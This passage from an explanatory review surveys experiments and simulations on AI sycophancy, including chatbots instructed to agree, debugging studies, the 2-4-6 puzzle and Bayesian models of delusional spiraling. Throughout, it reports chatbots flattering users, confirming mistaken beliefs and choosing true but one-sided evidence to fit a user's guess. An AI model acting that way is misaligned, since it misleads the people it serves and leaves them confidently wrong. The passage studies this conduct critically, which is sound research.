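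Batista and Griffiths (2026) give an everyday example in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. A chatbot is likely to agree whether a user asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. A user who asks only one of these questions sees only a sensible answer.

The result also suggests why research on human flattery has found much evidence that it increases liking but little that it changes beliefs. A colleague who calls a manager's plan brilliant pleases her, but often tells her nothing new about the plan. If praise mainly produces enjoyment, ingratiation should raise liking more than performance ratings, as Gordon found.

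There are two reasons for caution here. First, the experiment's five groups had roughly 240 people each, so a small effect of bare validation on attitudes could have gone undetected. Second, a chatbot has far fewer facts to select from when it advises on a quarrel between two sisters than when it discusses politics. It has only the user's own account of the quarrel, so it can be one-sided mainly by leaving out the other sister's point of view, as Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies tended to do. Bare approval may also matter more when the user has asked whether she behaved well, because the approval then answers her question.

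### Four personas of the same model

The validating chatbots in these experiments had orders to validate, and most people use assistants that have no such orders. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, therefore compared an ordinary assistant with versions on both sides of it. Using the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, they wrote instructions for three personas and left a fourth, the default, without any:

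- The accuracy-first persona, which they call "objective", had to judge claims on their merits, point out errors and hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. It also had to be "direct and respectful, not combative".
- The mildly sycophantic persona had to begin with agreement and raise any concerns gently.
- The strongly sycophantic persona had to agree with the user, never say that the user was wrong, and back down if challenged.

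Naveed and Fain first ran the personas through published tests of sycophancy. The table shows how often each one did the following:

| Persona | Validated the user | Accepted the user's assumptions | Cleared both sides of the same quarrel | Still answered correctly after repeated pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 50% | 20% | 19% | 82% |
| Default | 78% | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 59% | 41% | 45% |
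| Strongly sycophantic | 94% | 72% | 63% | 9% |

All four scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test without user pressure. The instructions had changed how readily the model gave in to pressure but had barely affected its knowledge.

Two hundred people then each discussed three proposals with one of the personas: that social media companies should moderate content more strongly, that a four-day working week should become standard, and that governments should ban single-use plastics. The discussions were short, with an average of 3.4 exchanges. Afterwards participants rated the assistant on five-point scales. The next table shows how many points lower they rated the accuracy-first persona than each of the others, with 95% confidence intervals:

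| Compared with | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.78 (0.53 to 1.03) | 0.64 (0.39 to 0.90) |
| Mildly sycophantic | 0.71 (0.44 to 0.97) | 0.47 (0.18 to 0.76) |
| Strongly sycophantic | 0.81 (0.56 to 1.06) | 0.52 (0.22 to 0.81) |

Participants also trusted the accuracy-first persona less than the default, by 0.52 points (0.25 to 0.78), and had less confidence in its information and reasoning. They rated it the least respectful version, although it was the most likely to stand by a correct answer. Its average for respect was still 3.66 out of 5, so they did not dislike it.

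The assistant's manner may have been to blame as much as its disagreement. It was told to skip unnecessary praise and keep answers brief, so it was probably curt as well as independent, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. An assistant that disagreed warmly might have done better, as the warm critic did in the written dilemmas.

The default did not differ significantly from either sycophantic persona in respect, satisfaction or trust. Judging by the differences in the table, satisfaction was about 0.12 points higher with the default than with the strongly sycophantic persona. With only about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

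Opinions changed about equally often with all four personas. Participants moved at least one step on the five-point agreement scale in 36% of discussions with the accuracy-first persona, 38% with the default, 36% with the mildly sycophantic one and 39% with the strongly sycophantic one.

In a second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the personas, which could comment on the email but not rewrite it. People with the accuracy-first persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but only the difference between the accuracy-first and mildly sycophantic personas was statistically significant. An automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. This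 suggests that sycophantic feedback did little harm on an easy task, but 64% of participants described their written English as advanced and may have had little to gain from blunter criticism.

### Why the findings on opinions differ

Rathje and colleagues found that sycophancy hardened political opinions, while Naveed and Fain found no difference in how often opinions changed. These results conflict less than they seem to, mostly because the two teams measured different things.

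A count of changes doesn't show whether a persona made people more or less convinced of their views. Some of Naveed and Fain's other figures are consistent with the political experiments. Opinions moved further from neutral in 19% of discussions with the accuracy-first persona, compared with 26% to 28% for the other three. People who had the accuracy-first persona also shifted 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the proposals, relative to those who had the default. That shift was statistically significant, so the personas did influence opinions differently, even though they changed them equally often.

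Confidence shows a similar pattern. It rose by an average of 0.38 points after the conversations, with no significant difference between personas. But it fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first persona (about 21) and only 4% of those with the default (about 5). These counts are too small for a precise estimate, and the overall test of differences between the personas narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Confidence also fell in 10% of discussions with the strongly sycophantic persona, which is hard to explain if more agreement always protects confidence. A few people may have found such eager agreement unconvincing, or the figure may be noise.

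Naveed and Fain could also easily have missed an effect of the size that the political experiments found. The first political experiment had about 270 people per group, five times as many as Naveed and Fain had per persona. The extremity effect was less than 3% of the scale's range. One step on a five-point scale is a quarter of the range, so only about one participant in nine would have to move a single step to produce an average shift that small. With about 150 discussions per persona, the margin of error on a difference in how often opinions changed is around 11 percentage points.

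The topics may also have made a difference, though it is hard to say in which direction. People identify with their opinions on abortion more than with their opinions on plastic bags, so they may enjoy agreement about abortion more and resent disagreement more. They are also less likely to change their minds about it. A weaker opinion on the four-day week is easier to change, which fits the 37% of discussions that ended with some change of opinion, but such an opinion can change under any persona.

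Both teams found that people like an assistant less when it challenges them, but their results differ on whether the default assistant is sycophantic. In the political experiment, unprompted GPT-4o had no significant effect on how extreme people's views were, which suggests it is close to neutral. But people in the policy discussions rated the default assistant much as they rated the sycophantic personas, which suggests it also flatters users.

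In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the economists Conlon and Schwardmann offer evidence that an assistant can be sycophantic and still move people away from their initial leanings. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chat, after a chat with a default assistant or after a chat with a more sycophantic version. The default assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 kinds of task. Yet after chatting with it, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat.

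Their explanation is that the default's replies still contained enough useful information and counter-arguments to outweigh its agreeable tone. That fits the political experiment in which facts rather than validation moved opinions. It also fits the Financial Times data editor's argument, summarised in Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026), that AI tends to draw users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected a different result, predicting that AI advice would push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

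Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic version weakened this moderating effect but did not make people more extreme than those who had no chat, whereas the validating chatbots in the political experiments did. One possible reason is that people deciding how to split an investment often haven't considered the other side, so even a few opposing arguments help them, while people discussing abortion already know the opposing arguments and mostly get new arguments for their own side. Conlon and Schwardmann also measured choices, many with money at stake, and choices may respond differently from stated attitudes.

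### The default assistant as a standard of comparison

People need some idea of how much praise is normal to recognise when it is excessive. In an office where everybody calls every report excellent, "excellent" stops sounding like flattery, and a colleague who offers mild criticism sounds hostile. Users of AI assistants may be in a similar position. Half of Naveed and Fain's participants in the policy discussions used chatbots every day, and 81% discussed opinions, current affairs or personal topics with them at least sometimes. Their idea of a normal reply presumably came from assistants much like the default one, which on one test agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time, when 50% would be neutral.

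Switching to another company's assistant probably wouldn't give users a better standard. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found that the experiment's default assistant was about as sycophantic as the average model.

This would explain why participants marked down the accuracy-first persona but did not detectably mark down the strongly sycophantic one. The accuracy-first persona was noticeably different from what they were used to, whereas the strongly sycophantic persona was only slightly more sycophantic. On this account, users judge an assistant's objectivity against a standard already tilted in their favour, so an impartial assistant seems slanted against them.

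But participants may also have seen less difference than the test scores suggest. The two sycophantic personas validated users equally often and differed most in how they responded when a user pushed back with a wrong answer. Someone who exchanges three or four messages about the four-day week may never push back, and the question has no wrong answer. If the default and the strongly sycophantic persona produced similar conversations, participants had little to notice, whatever they were used to.

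With more participants and a clearer contrast between versions, Conlon and Schwardmann did find that people rated the more sycophantic assistant as less useful and less enjoyable than the default. People may have recognised the flattery and discounted it, or they may have had less help with their decisions. The ratings don't show which, but either way the result counts against the idea that users always want more agreement. Rathje and colleagues found that users strongly preferred validating chatbots, but the alternative was a chatbot that argued with them. Together, these results suggest that people dislike being challenged and gain little from more agreement than ordinary assistants already provide.

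Knowing that chatbots flatter people did not seem to matter much. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in how AI advice affected choices between people who named flattery or sycophancy as a drawback of AI tools and those who did not. General knowledge of the tendency may not help someone much if they have no neutral reply to compare with the one they received.

A biased standard also causes trouble for researchers, because using a default assistant as the neutral condition hides part of flattery's effect, as neutral replies would have done in the conflict experiments. Naveed and Fain avoided this by including an accuracy-first persona. Without it, their policy study would have shown four-star ratings for every persona and no difference to explain. But each participant used only one persona and had to judge it against chatbots they remembered. A more direct test would give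 the same person the default's answer and the accuracy-first answer to the same question, in random order, and ask how flattering each one was. If habit hides the flattery, people who read the accuracy-first answer first should find the default noticeably more flattering than people who read the default first.

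## Agreement in tasks with a right answer

Experiments on quarrels and politics can show that a flattering chatbot influenced people, but rarely that it left them mistaken. Tasks such as fixing a faulty computer program or solving a number puzzle have a right answer, so researchers can measure how much a chatbot's agreement harms a user who starts out wrong, and whether the user can tell.

### Students repairing faulty programs

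In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty programs. One program predicted people's incomes and the other predicted wine quality, and the researchers had planted four errors in each. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and could ask a chatbot for help. Each student had a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. The researchers varied the order and which chatbot went with which program.

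Both chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, read each question and gave both chatbots a list of the student's likely misconceptions. With this list, the less sycophantic chatbot corrected mistakes without being told to. The other chatbot was instructed to be sycophantic. When a question contained no mistake, an automated judge found no significant difference between the two in accuracy or in how much they validated the student.

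The researchers encouraged students to begin with their own theories about what was wrong, because in pilot sessions, open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" had given the sycophantic chatbot nothing to agree with.

With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement possible from fixing every planted error. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which was not significantly different from no improvement. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 72 percentage points for the difference, so the harm is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

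Bo and colleagues also had students rate 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Students who started with a wrong belief moved significantly towards the truth with the less sycophantic chatbot but not with the sycophantic one. Neither chatbot significantly changed confidence in beliefs that were already correct. The sycophantic chatbot therefore seems to have left false beliefs uncorrected more than it created new ones. The number of statements students got right did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the corrections mostly affected how strongly students held their beliefs.

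Bo and colleagues found that students put misconceptions into their questions about equally often with a sycophantic chatbot and with another chatbot. Students also followed the two chatbots' advice about equally often, but the advice differed. The researchers counted it as over-reliance when a student asked a mistaken question, got a confirming answer and acted on it. This took up 47% of students' work with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other.

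Some of that gap follows from the definition, because nobody can over-rely in this sense on a chatbot that corrects them. It is more informative that students were similarly willing to follow both chatbots, since this means they did not discount the sycophantic one in practice. One student asked it a question based on a mistaken idea, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the idea, and spent several turns trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

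Correction did not always work either. Another student believed that the income program could not be overfitting (memorising its training data instead of learning a general pattern) because it used only six features. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly told the student that the program was overfitting. The student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable for giving it.

Sycophantic feedback did no detectable harm in the email study by Naveed and Fain, perhaps because a shop can still understand from an email with a few weak sentences that it sent the wrong headphones. By contrast, a student who spends ten minutes on an imaginary error leaves the four real ones uncorrected.

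The less sycophantic chatbot was also unusually good because it had a list of the student's misconceptions, prepared using the solutions, which an ordinary assistant would not have. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their two chatbots may exaggerate the effect of sycophancy, both for this reason and because students who ask more open questions give a chatbot fewer mistakes to confirm.

### What the students noticed

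After both tasks, the researchers asked students to describe any differences between the two chatbots, without suggesting that there were any. Seven of the 24 (29%) described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot being more agreeable or offering fewer alternatives. Five noticed other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and 12 noticed none. With so few students, the true share who would notice a difference related to sycophancy could be from about 13% to 51%. The students had spent only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, and many recalled differences only when pressed.

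Students did not rate the chatbots significantly differently for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. But they said the less sycophantic one had helped them consider more alternatives, and they thought their program had improved more with it. So they had noticed some effects of the agreement without attributing them to the chatbot. Some blamed themselves, including one student who said that agreement from chatbots "makes me take things with a grain of salt" but blamed a poor result with the sycophantic chatbot on their own uninformed questions.

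General knowledge of sycophancy did not help students much in spotting it. Twelve described chatbots outside the experiment that had given inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with them, but only four of those 12 were among the seven who noticed the sycophancy in the experiment. At least two of the seven had still relied too much on the sycophantic chatbot, though they may have recognised its agreeableness only in hindsight, once they had another to compare it with.

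Praise would have been a poor clue to which chatbot was more sycophantic. In an example from Bo and colleagues, even the less sycophantic one opens with "Great idea" before correcting the student. Students needed to notice whether the chatbot's answer depended on the actual problem in the program or on their own diagnosis, which they could not easily do without already knowing the answer.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

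A chatbot can also mislead a user without endorsing anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The solver sees the numbers 2-4-6 and must work out the rule behind them. Wason's participants mostly tested sequences that fitted their current guess. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would try 8-10-12, learn that it fitted the rule and become more confident, although the true rule was "increasing numbers".

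Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers are even" and had a chatbot supply the sequences. They recruited 557 people online. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and the chatbot (GPT-5.1) produced the other two. The table shows how participants fared with four versions of it:

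| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a prepared list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As it liked (the default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

If a participant guessed "increases by 2", for example, the confirming version might offer 8-10-12 and the contradicting version 2-8-14. Both sequences satisfy the true rule, so neither chatbot gave false information.

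Participants with random sequences found the rule about five times as often as those with the default chatbot, a difference of 23.6 percentage points (95% CI, 13.2 to 34.0). Random sequences probably did better than contradicting ones because they ruled out more wrong ideas. The contradicting sequence 2-8-14, for example, rules out "increases by 2" but not the idea that the numbers have to rise in equal steps.

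The large fall in confidence among people who saw random sequences was mostly appropriate, since about 70% of them still had the wrong rule at the end. About 16% of them dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming sequences. But even if none of the dropouts had found the rule, about a quarter of the random group would have found it.

The comparison between confirming and contradicting sequences is less conclusive. The difference in confidence was large (d = 1.04), but the difference in discovery was only 5.7 points and not statistically significant. Batista and Griffiths also report that the default chatbot was statistically equivalent to the confirming one, but they counted any difference in discovery under 11.9 points as equivalent. That margin is generous when only 5.9% of people succeed, and it is wider than the 8.2-point gap between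 the default and contradicting chatbots, which they treat as a real difference. A safer conclusion is that the default chatbot did much worse than random sequences, with no sign that it did better than deliberate confirmation.

A fifth version was instructed to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but had no instructions about which sequences to choose. Of its users, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share with the default chatbot. With around 100 people in each group, the difference could be chance, but it gives no reason to think that extra praise made the puzzle harder. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it and look for supporting examples, much as Wason's participants did for themselves. If so, the default chatbot's choice of sequences may not have been an attempt to please.

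### Why a fitting example can mean nothing

Batista and Griffiths argue that this kind of agreement can mislead people who don't want to be flattered. Their argument uses Bayes' theorem, which gives the correct way to revise a belief given evidence. How much an example should count depends on how likely the user was to see it under each possible rule, and that depends on how the chatbot chose it.

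Suppose a user is considering two rules (the numbers here are invented). The narrow rule allows 10 cases. The broad rule, which is the true one, allows those 10 and 90 others. She starts out thinking the rules are equally likely and mentions the narrow one to a chatbot, which gives her an example that fits it.

Suppose she assumes the example was drawn at random from the cases that fit the true rule. She would then have a 1 in 10 chance of seeing it under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one. This tenfold difference moves the odds from 1:1 to 10:1 in favor of the narrow rule, which raises her belief in it to about 91%. A second fitting example moves the odds to 100:1, or about 99%.

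Now suppose she knows that the chatbot picks examples to fit her guess. It would choose from the same 10 cases whichever rule was true, so her chance of seeing this one is 1 in 10 either way. The example isn't evidence for either rule, and her belief should stay at 50%.

She might also suspect the chatbot without being sure. The middle column of this table assumes that she thinks there is an even chance that it picks every example to fit her guess:

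| Fitting examples seen | She assumes random draws | She suspects selection | She knows of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One | 91% | 65% | 50% |
| Two | 99% | 66% | 50% |

If she suspects that the chatbot is choosing which examples to show her, her belief in the narrow rule can never pass 67%, however many fitting examples she sees. Each new one is evidence for the narrow rule, but also that the chatbot is choosing.

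To see through the agreement in this case, the user has to work out how the chatbot selected its evidence, because it may offer no praise and every example it gives is genuine. The one-sided facts that hardened opinions in the political chats work in a similar way. The user could protect herself by asking for a case that satisfies the true rule but breaks her own. If the broad rule is true, 90 of its 100 cases would do that, and one would be enough to show that her rule is wrong.

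Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that a group of such users learns nothing on average, even as its members grow more certain. In the illustration, if 50 unsuspecting users guess the narrow rule and 50 guess the broad one, and each gets an example drawn from their own guess, the first 50 become 91% sure of the narrow rule. About five of the other 50 get an example that fits both rules and also become 91% sure of the narrow one. The remaining 45 get an example that rules it out. The average belief in the narrow rule is 55 × 91% divided by 100, or 50%, the same as at the start. If the examples had been drawn at random from the true rule, about 90 of the 100 users would have learned that the narrow rule was false.

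This account does not require users to want to think well of themselves. But the experiment does not rule out that this desire played a role, because Batista and Griffiths did not report asking participants how they thought the chatbot chose its sequences. Some may have taken the sequences for random draws, and others may have enjoyed being right.

### An ideal reasoner who knows about sycophancy

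If the difficulty is working out how a chatbot selects its evidence, users who know that it may be sycophantic ought to cope better. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested this with a computer simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain why some people became certain of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. One of these people, an accountant named Eugene Torres, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe.

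The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires. She wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out undecided. In each round of conversation:

1. She voices an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to how strongly she believes each side.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two relevant facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
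3. It reports one fact. An impartial reply reports either at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she voiced, even if the claim is false.
4. She updates her belief and the next round begins.

The chatbot's level of sycophancy is the proportion of its replies that are sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at some point. They call this outcome a catastrophic delusional spiral.

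A user who assumed that the chatbot was impartial rarely became certain of something false when the assumption was correct. The rate of false certainty was significantly higher when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were. In that case the chatbot's claims carried no information about the world, so the user became certain of whichever opinion she happened to voice first. A chatbot that made things up at random misled her less often, because its errors did not build on her earlier statements.

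Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the simulation, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that points the wrong way 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can choose between two facts, and the chance that at least one points the wrong way is 64%. When the simulated user voices the false opinion, the chatbot can therefore support it with a true fact in almost two rounds out of three. She treats these facts as random samples and concludes that most of the evidence is on her side.

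Chandra and colleagues then gave the user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies. She did not know how often this one was sycophantic, and had to estimate that from the conversation while also working out the truth. Her rate of false certainty was much lower at every level of sycophancy, but it did not always fall to the rate with an impartial chatbot:

| Chatbot | User | Share of sycophantic replies at which false certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot |
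|---|---|---|
| May invent claims | Unaware | 10% and above |
| Reports only true facts | Unaware | 10% and above |
| May invent claims | Aware | 10% to 50% |
| Reports only true facts | Aware | 20% and above |

Moderate sycophancy was more dangerous to the aware user than extreme sycophancy. If a chatbot invents support for nearly everything she says, she soon notices, ignores the chatbot and remains undecided. If it is sycophantic only some of the time, she correctly concludes that its replies contain some information, keeps learning from them and is occasionally misled. She was also worse off with a chatbot that reported only true facts than with one that made facts up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selecting true facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing false ones.

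The remaining risk to the aware user is small, however. By probability theory, someone who starts at 50:50 with correct assumptions will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations. The aware user's assumptions about the chatbot are correct, so her rate cannot exceed about 1% when averaged evenly over all levels of sycophancy. The unaware user's rate climbs to 50%. Chandra and colleagues argue that small increases still matter at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

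United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* calls the paper by Chandra and colleagues a "formal mathematical proof" that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed", however sceptical the user is at first. The paper reports a simulation with no human participants. Even when the chatbot was wholly sycophantic and the simulated user didn't know it, the user ended up certain of the truth as often as of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues also report that users who started out closer to the truth were misled less often. The simulated users had no other source of information, while a real user could ask a doctor.

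In other respects, real users are worse off than the aware user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its facts and keeps a perfect running estimate of how often it does so. Someone who has only heard that chatbots flatter people has neither advantage. According to Chandra and colleagues, chat transcripts show that Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

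## When users do notice the flattery

Torres and Brooks were slow to suspect their chatbots, but in several experiments people noticed sycophancy within minutes, and some thought less of the chatbot for it. The flattery in these experiments was usually more obvious than in the studies of quarrels and faulty programs, which helps explain when people recognise it.

### Agreement with and without compliments

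Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated a chatbot's opinions from its manner. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. They chose this topic because opinion on it was fairly evenly divided, with 45% of people in a pretest holding positive views and 40% negative ones.

The chatbot always began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. After that, its behaviour depended on two sets of instructions:

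- Stance: an adapting chatbot argued only for the participant's side, while a consistent one kept presenting both benefits and risks.
- Demeanour: a complimentary chatbot was warm and used phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", while a neutral one avoided praise and emotion.

Each participant talked to one of the four resulting versions. Afterwards they rated how artificial and insincere it had seemed, and whether it was pretending in order to please its users. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to get a score for authenticity from 1 to 7:

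| Demeanour | Adapted to the participant | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with the participant made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. The two effects differ by 0.86 points, and the reported standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 1.65 for that difference. Compliments therefore probably changed how people took the agreement, but how much is uncertain. Neither effect is clear on its own. Sun and Wang call the 0.48-point drop for the complimentary chatbot significant, but the same calculation gives an interval from a drop of 1.04 points to a rise of 0.08.

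Participants' comments fit the pattern. Of those who used the complimentary, adapting chatbot, 26 described it as too agreeable or insincere, nearly half if the four groups were about equal in size. One compared it to a "yes man" whom people stop taking seriously. A man who used the neutral, adapting chatbot also noticed that it agreed with him, but he thought he had earned the agreement because "I was making good points".

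Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal without much thought, but that praise and agreement together make them wonder about the motive. Their experiment doesn't establish the claim in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) that the chatbot's changes of opinion became much less noticeable without the compliments. Sun and Wang asked participants whether the chatbot's opinions had seemed to shift towards their own, but reported the answers only by stance, adapting or consistent. The adapting chatbots averaged 4.58 out of 7 and the consistent ones 4.01, so people were not very good at telling them apart. Participants may have overlooked the neutral chatbot's agreement, or noticed it and thought it deserved.

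The evidence on trust is less direct. In Sun and Wang's statistical model, demeanour altered the effect of agreement on authenticity, and people who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more. However, trust could have influenced the authenticity ratings rather than the reverse. Apart from its effect on authenticity, agreement also made participants feel less irritated and defensive, because the chatbot adapted to them. In the model, this raised trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.25 points, while compliments changed agreement's effect through authenticity by only 0.16. The complimentary chatbot that agreed with everyone may therefore have seemed fake without losing trust overall.

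There was also little sign that noticing the flattery helped people resist it. Participants' attitudes to driverless cars did not change significantly overall. In an exploratory analysis, Sun and Wang found that initial attitudes stayed the same or grew stronger in 73% of participants who used the neutral, adapting chatbot and 68% of those who used the complimentary, adapting one. For the chatbots that presented both sides, the figures were 57% with the neutral version and 60% with the complimentary one. With groups this small, all these differences could be due to chance.

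People who only read a conversation also seem to mind a fawning manner more than agreement. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people in three samples read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The ratings separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. The table shows how strongly each was correlated with trust in the second and third samples, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

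| Quality of the chatbot | Second sample | Third sample |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Excitement | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Readers trusted a chatbot less if they thought it was fawning, but not if they thought it had agreed with everything. These are correlations, so readers who already distrusted a chatbot may have been quicker to call it fawning. But the results are consistent with the style experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which approval raised trust in an AI's integrity only when the wording was plain.

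### How much validation is too much

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested degrees of approval instead of comparing two extremes. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write descriptions of conflicts and five kinds of reply to them, which three experts then checked:

| Level | How the reply treats the user's perspective |
|---|---|
| Critical | Questions or challenges it |
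| Neutral | Takes no clear side, in an impersonal tone |
| Affirmative | Supports it politely and within limits |
| Sycophantic | Takes the user's side, with strong approval and praise |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Endorses it completely and glorifies it |

After screening, Yu and Rau had 501 respondents for personal conflicts and 502 for conflicts at work. Each read a series of conflicts with one reply to each. They rated the AI's trustworthiness, competence and warmth, and said on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with six statements about sycophancy. In substance, these were that the AI:

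- was just telling me what I wanted to hear;
- matched my point of view;
- sided with me just to please me;
- gave praise that felt performative or exaggerated;
- would have agreed with me even if I had clearly been in the wrong;
- over-validated my perspective.

Respondents rated replies as more sycophantic the more approving they were, with the sharpest rise between affirmative and sycophantic replies. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell at the two sycophantic levels. Respondents therefore recognised excessive approval and rated the AI lower for it.

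However, they could find a reply plainly sycophantic and trust the AI only a little less for it. Judging by the reported test statistics, the level of approval accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in perceived sycophancy but less than 3% of the variation in trust.

The rise and fall may explain why other researchers found that flattery increased trust. If people distrust both harsh critics and gushing flatterers, an experiment comparing only these two could find more trust in either, depending on how harsh or gushing each is. Cheng and colleagues found more trust in the flatterer, but people might have trusted a moderately supportive adviser more than both. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more sycophantic assistant as less useful than an ordinary one, as Yu and Rau's results would predict.

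The loss of trust was clearest in conflicts at work and sometimes milder in personal relationships. Readers found critical replies the least warm and affirmative replies usually the warmest, but in personal relationship conflicts, warmth rose again for hyper-sycophantic replies. Someone reading about a conflict between friends may recognize that a reply is absurdly one-sided and still find it kind.

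Several features of the survey made flattery easier to spot than it would be in ordinary use. Respondents could compare replies across the series, and the six statements suggested that an AI might be flattering its user. That suggestion could also have lowered their trust ratings. The conflicts were invented, so respondents had no past behaviour of their own to defend. Yu and Rau did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's judgement of who was right.

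Real assistants' ordinary replies are probably seldom as effusive as the ones respondents caught most easily. Yu and Rau had ten recent models respond to 20 real conflicts without style instructions, then had the models rate all the replies on the same six statements. Average scores were mostly low to moderate, with the most sycophantic models a little above 4.3 out of 7. AI raters score differently from people, so these scores can't show how much people would trust the replies.

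### A chatbot that never disagrees

An early experiment measured both whether people kept using a flattering chatbot and what they said about it. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version told to be "excessively agreeable" and never correct the user. Participants wrote down an answer to each question before giving a final one. In between, they had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could skip it on the other two.

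Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version. The difference is 36 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21 to 51.

This is good evidence that people will abandon a chatbot that only echoes them, but it does little to show whether the flattery influenced them. The agreeable chatbot endorsed whatever answer a participant had already given, so anyone who "followed" it kept their own guess and might have done so without the chatbot.

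Carro showed half of each group the correct answers as they went along. Among those who used the agreeable chatbot and did not see the answers, 16 kept using and following it, even though 15 of them said it was unreliable or inaccurate and 12 explained that it tended to agree with them. They may have had little reason to stop, since the rules forbade them to look anything up and agreeing with the chatbot was quick.

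Participants also filled in a trust questionnaire before and after the task. Trust in the agreeable chatbot fell significantly among people who saw the correct answers, but not among those who didn't. Carro still concludes that trust fell regardless of whether people could check the answers. The comments support this conclusion better than the questionnaire does. With about 25 people in each subgroup, the experiment was too small to show whether the agreement itself lowered trust or people mainly reacted to learning that the chatbot had let them give wrong answers.

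Carro also rejected 70 other participants, or 41% of those who took part. Some had not followed instructions, but she excluded others because the agreeable chatbot had malfunctioned by prioritizing accuracy. That could happen in only one of the two groups, so the exclusions may have made the groups less comparable. They also made the chatbot appear more consistently sycophantic than it was.

Carro describes the sycophancy as "highly exaggerated". Most participants already knew how ordinary chatbots behaved, and many treated this one as an aberration. Of those who had used the sycophantic chatbot, 38% said they would keep using language models under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT. They had learned to distrust one unusual chatbot, but that does not necessarily make people more suspicious of the assistant they use every day.

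### How users test their own chatbots

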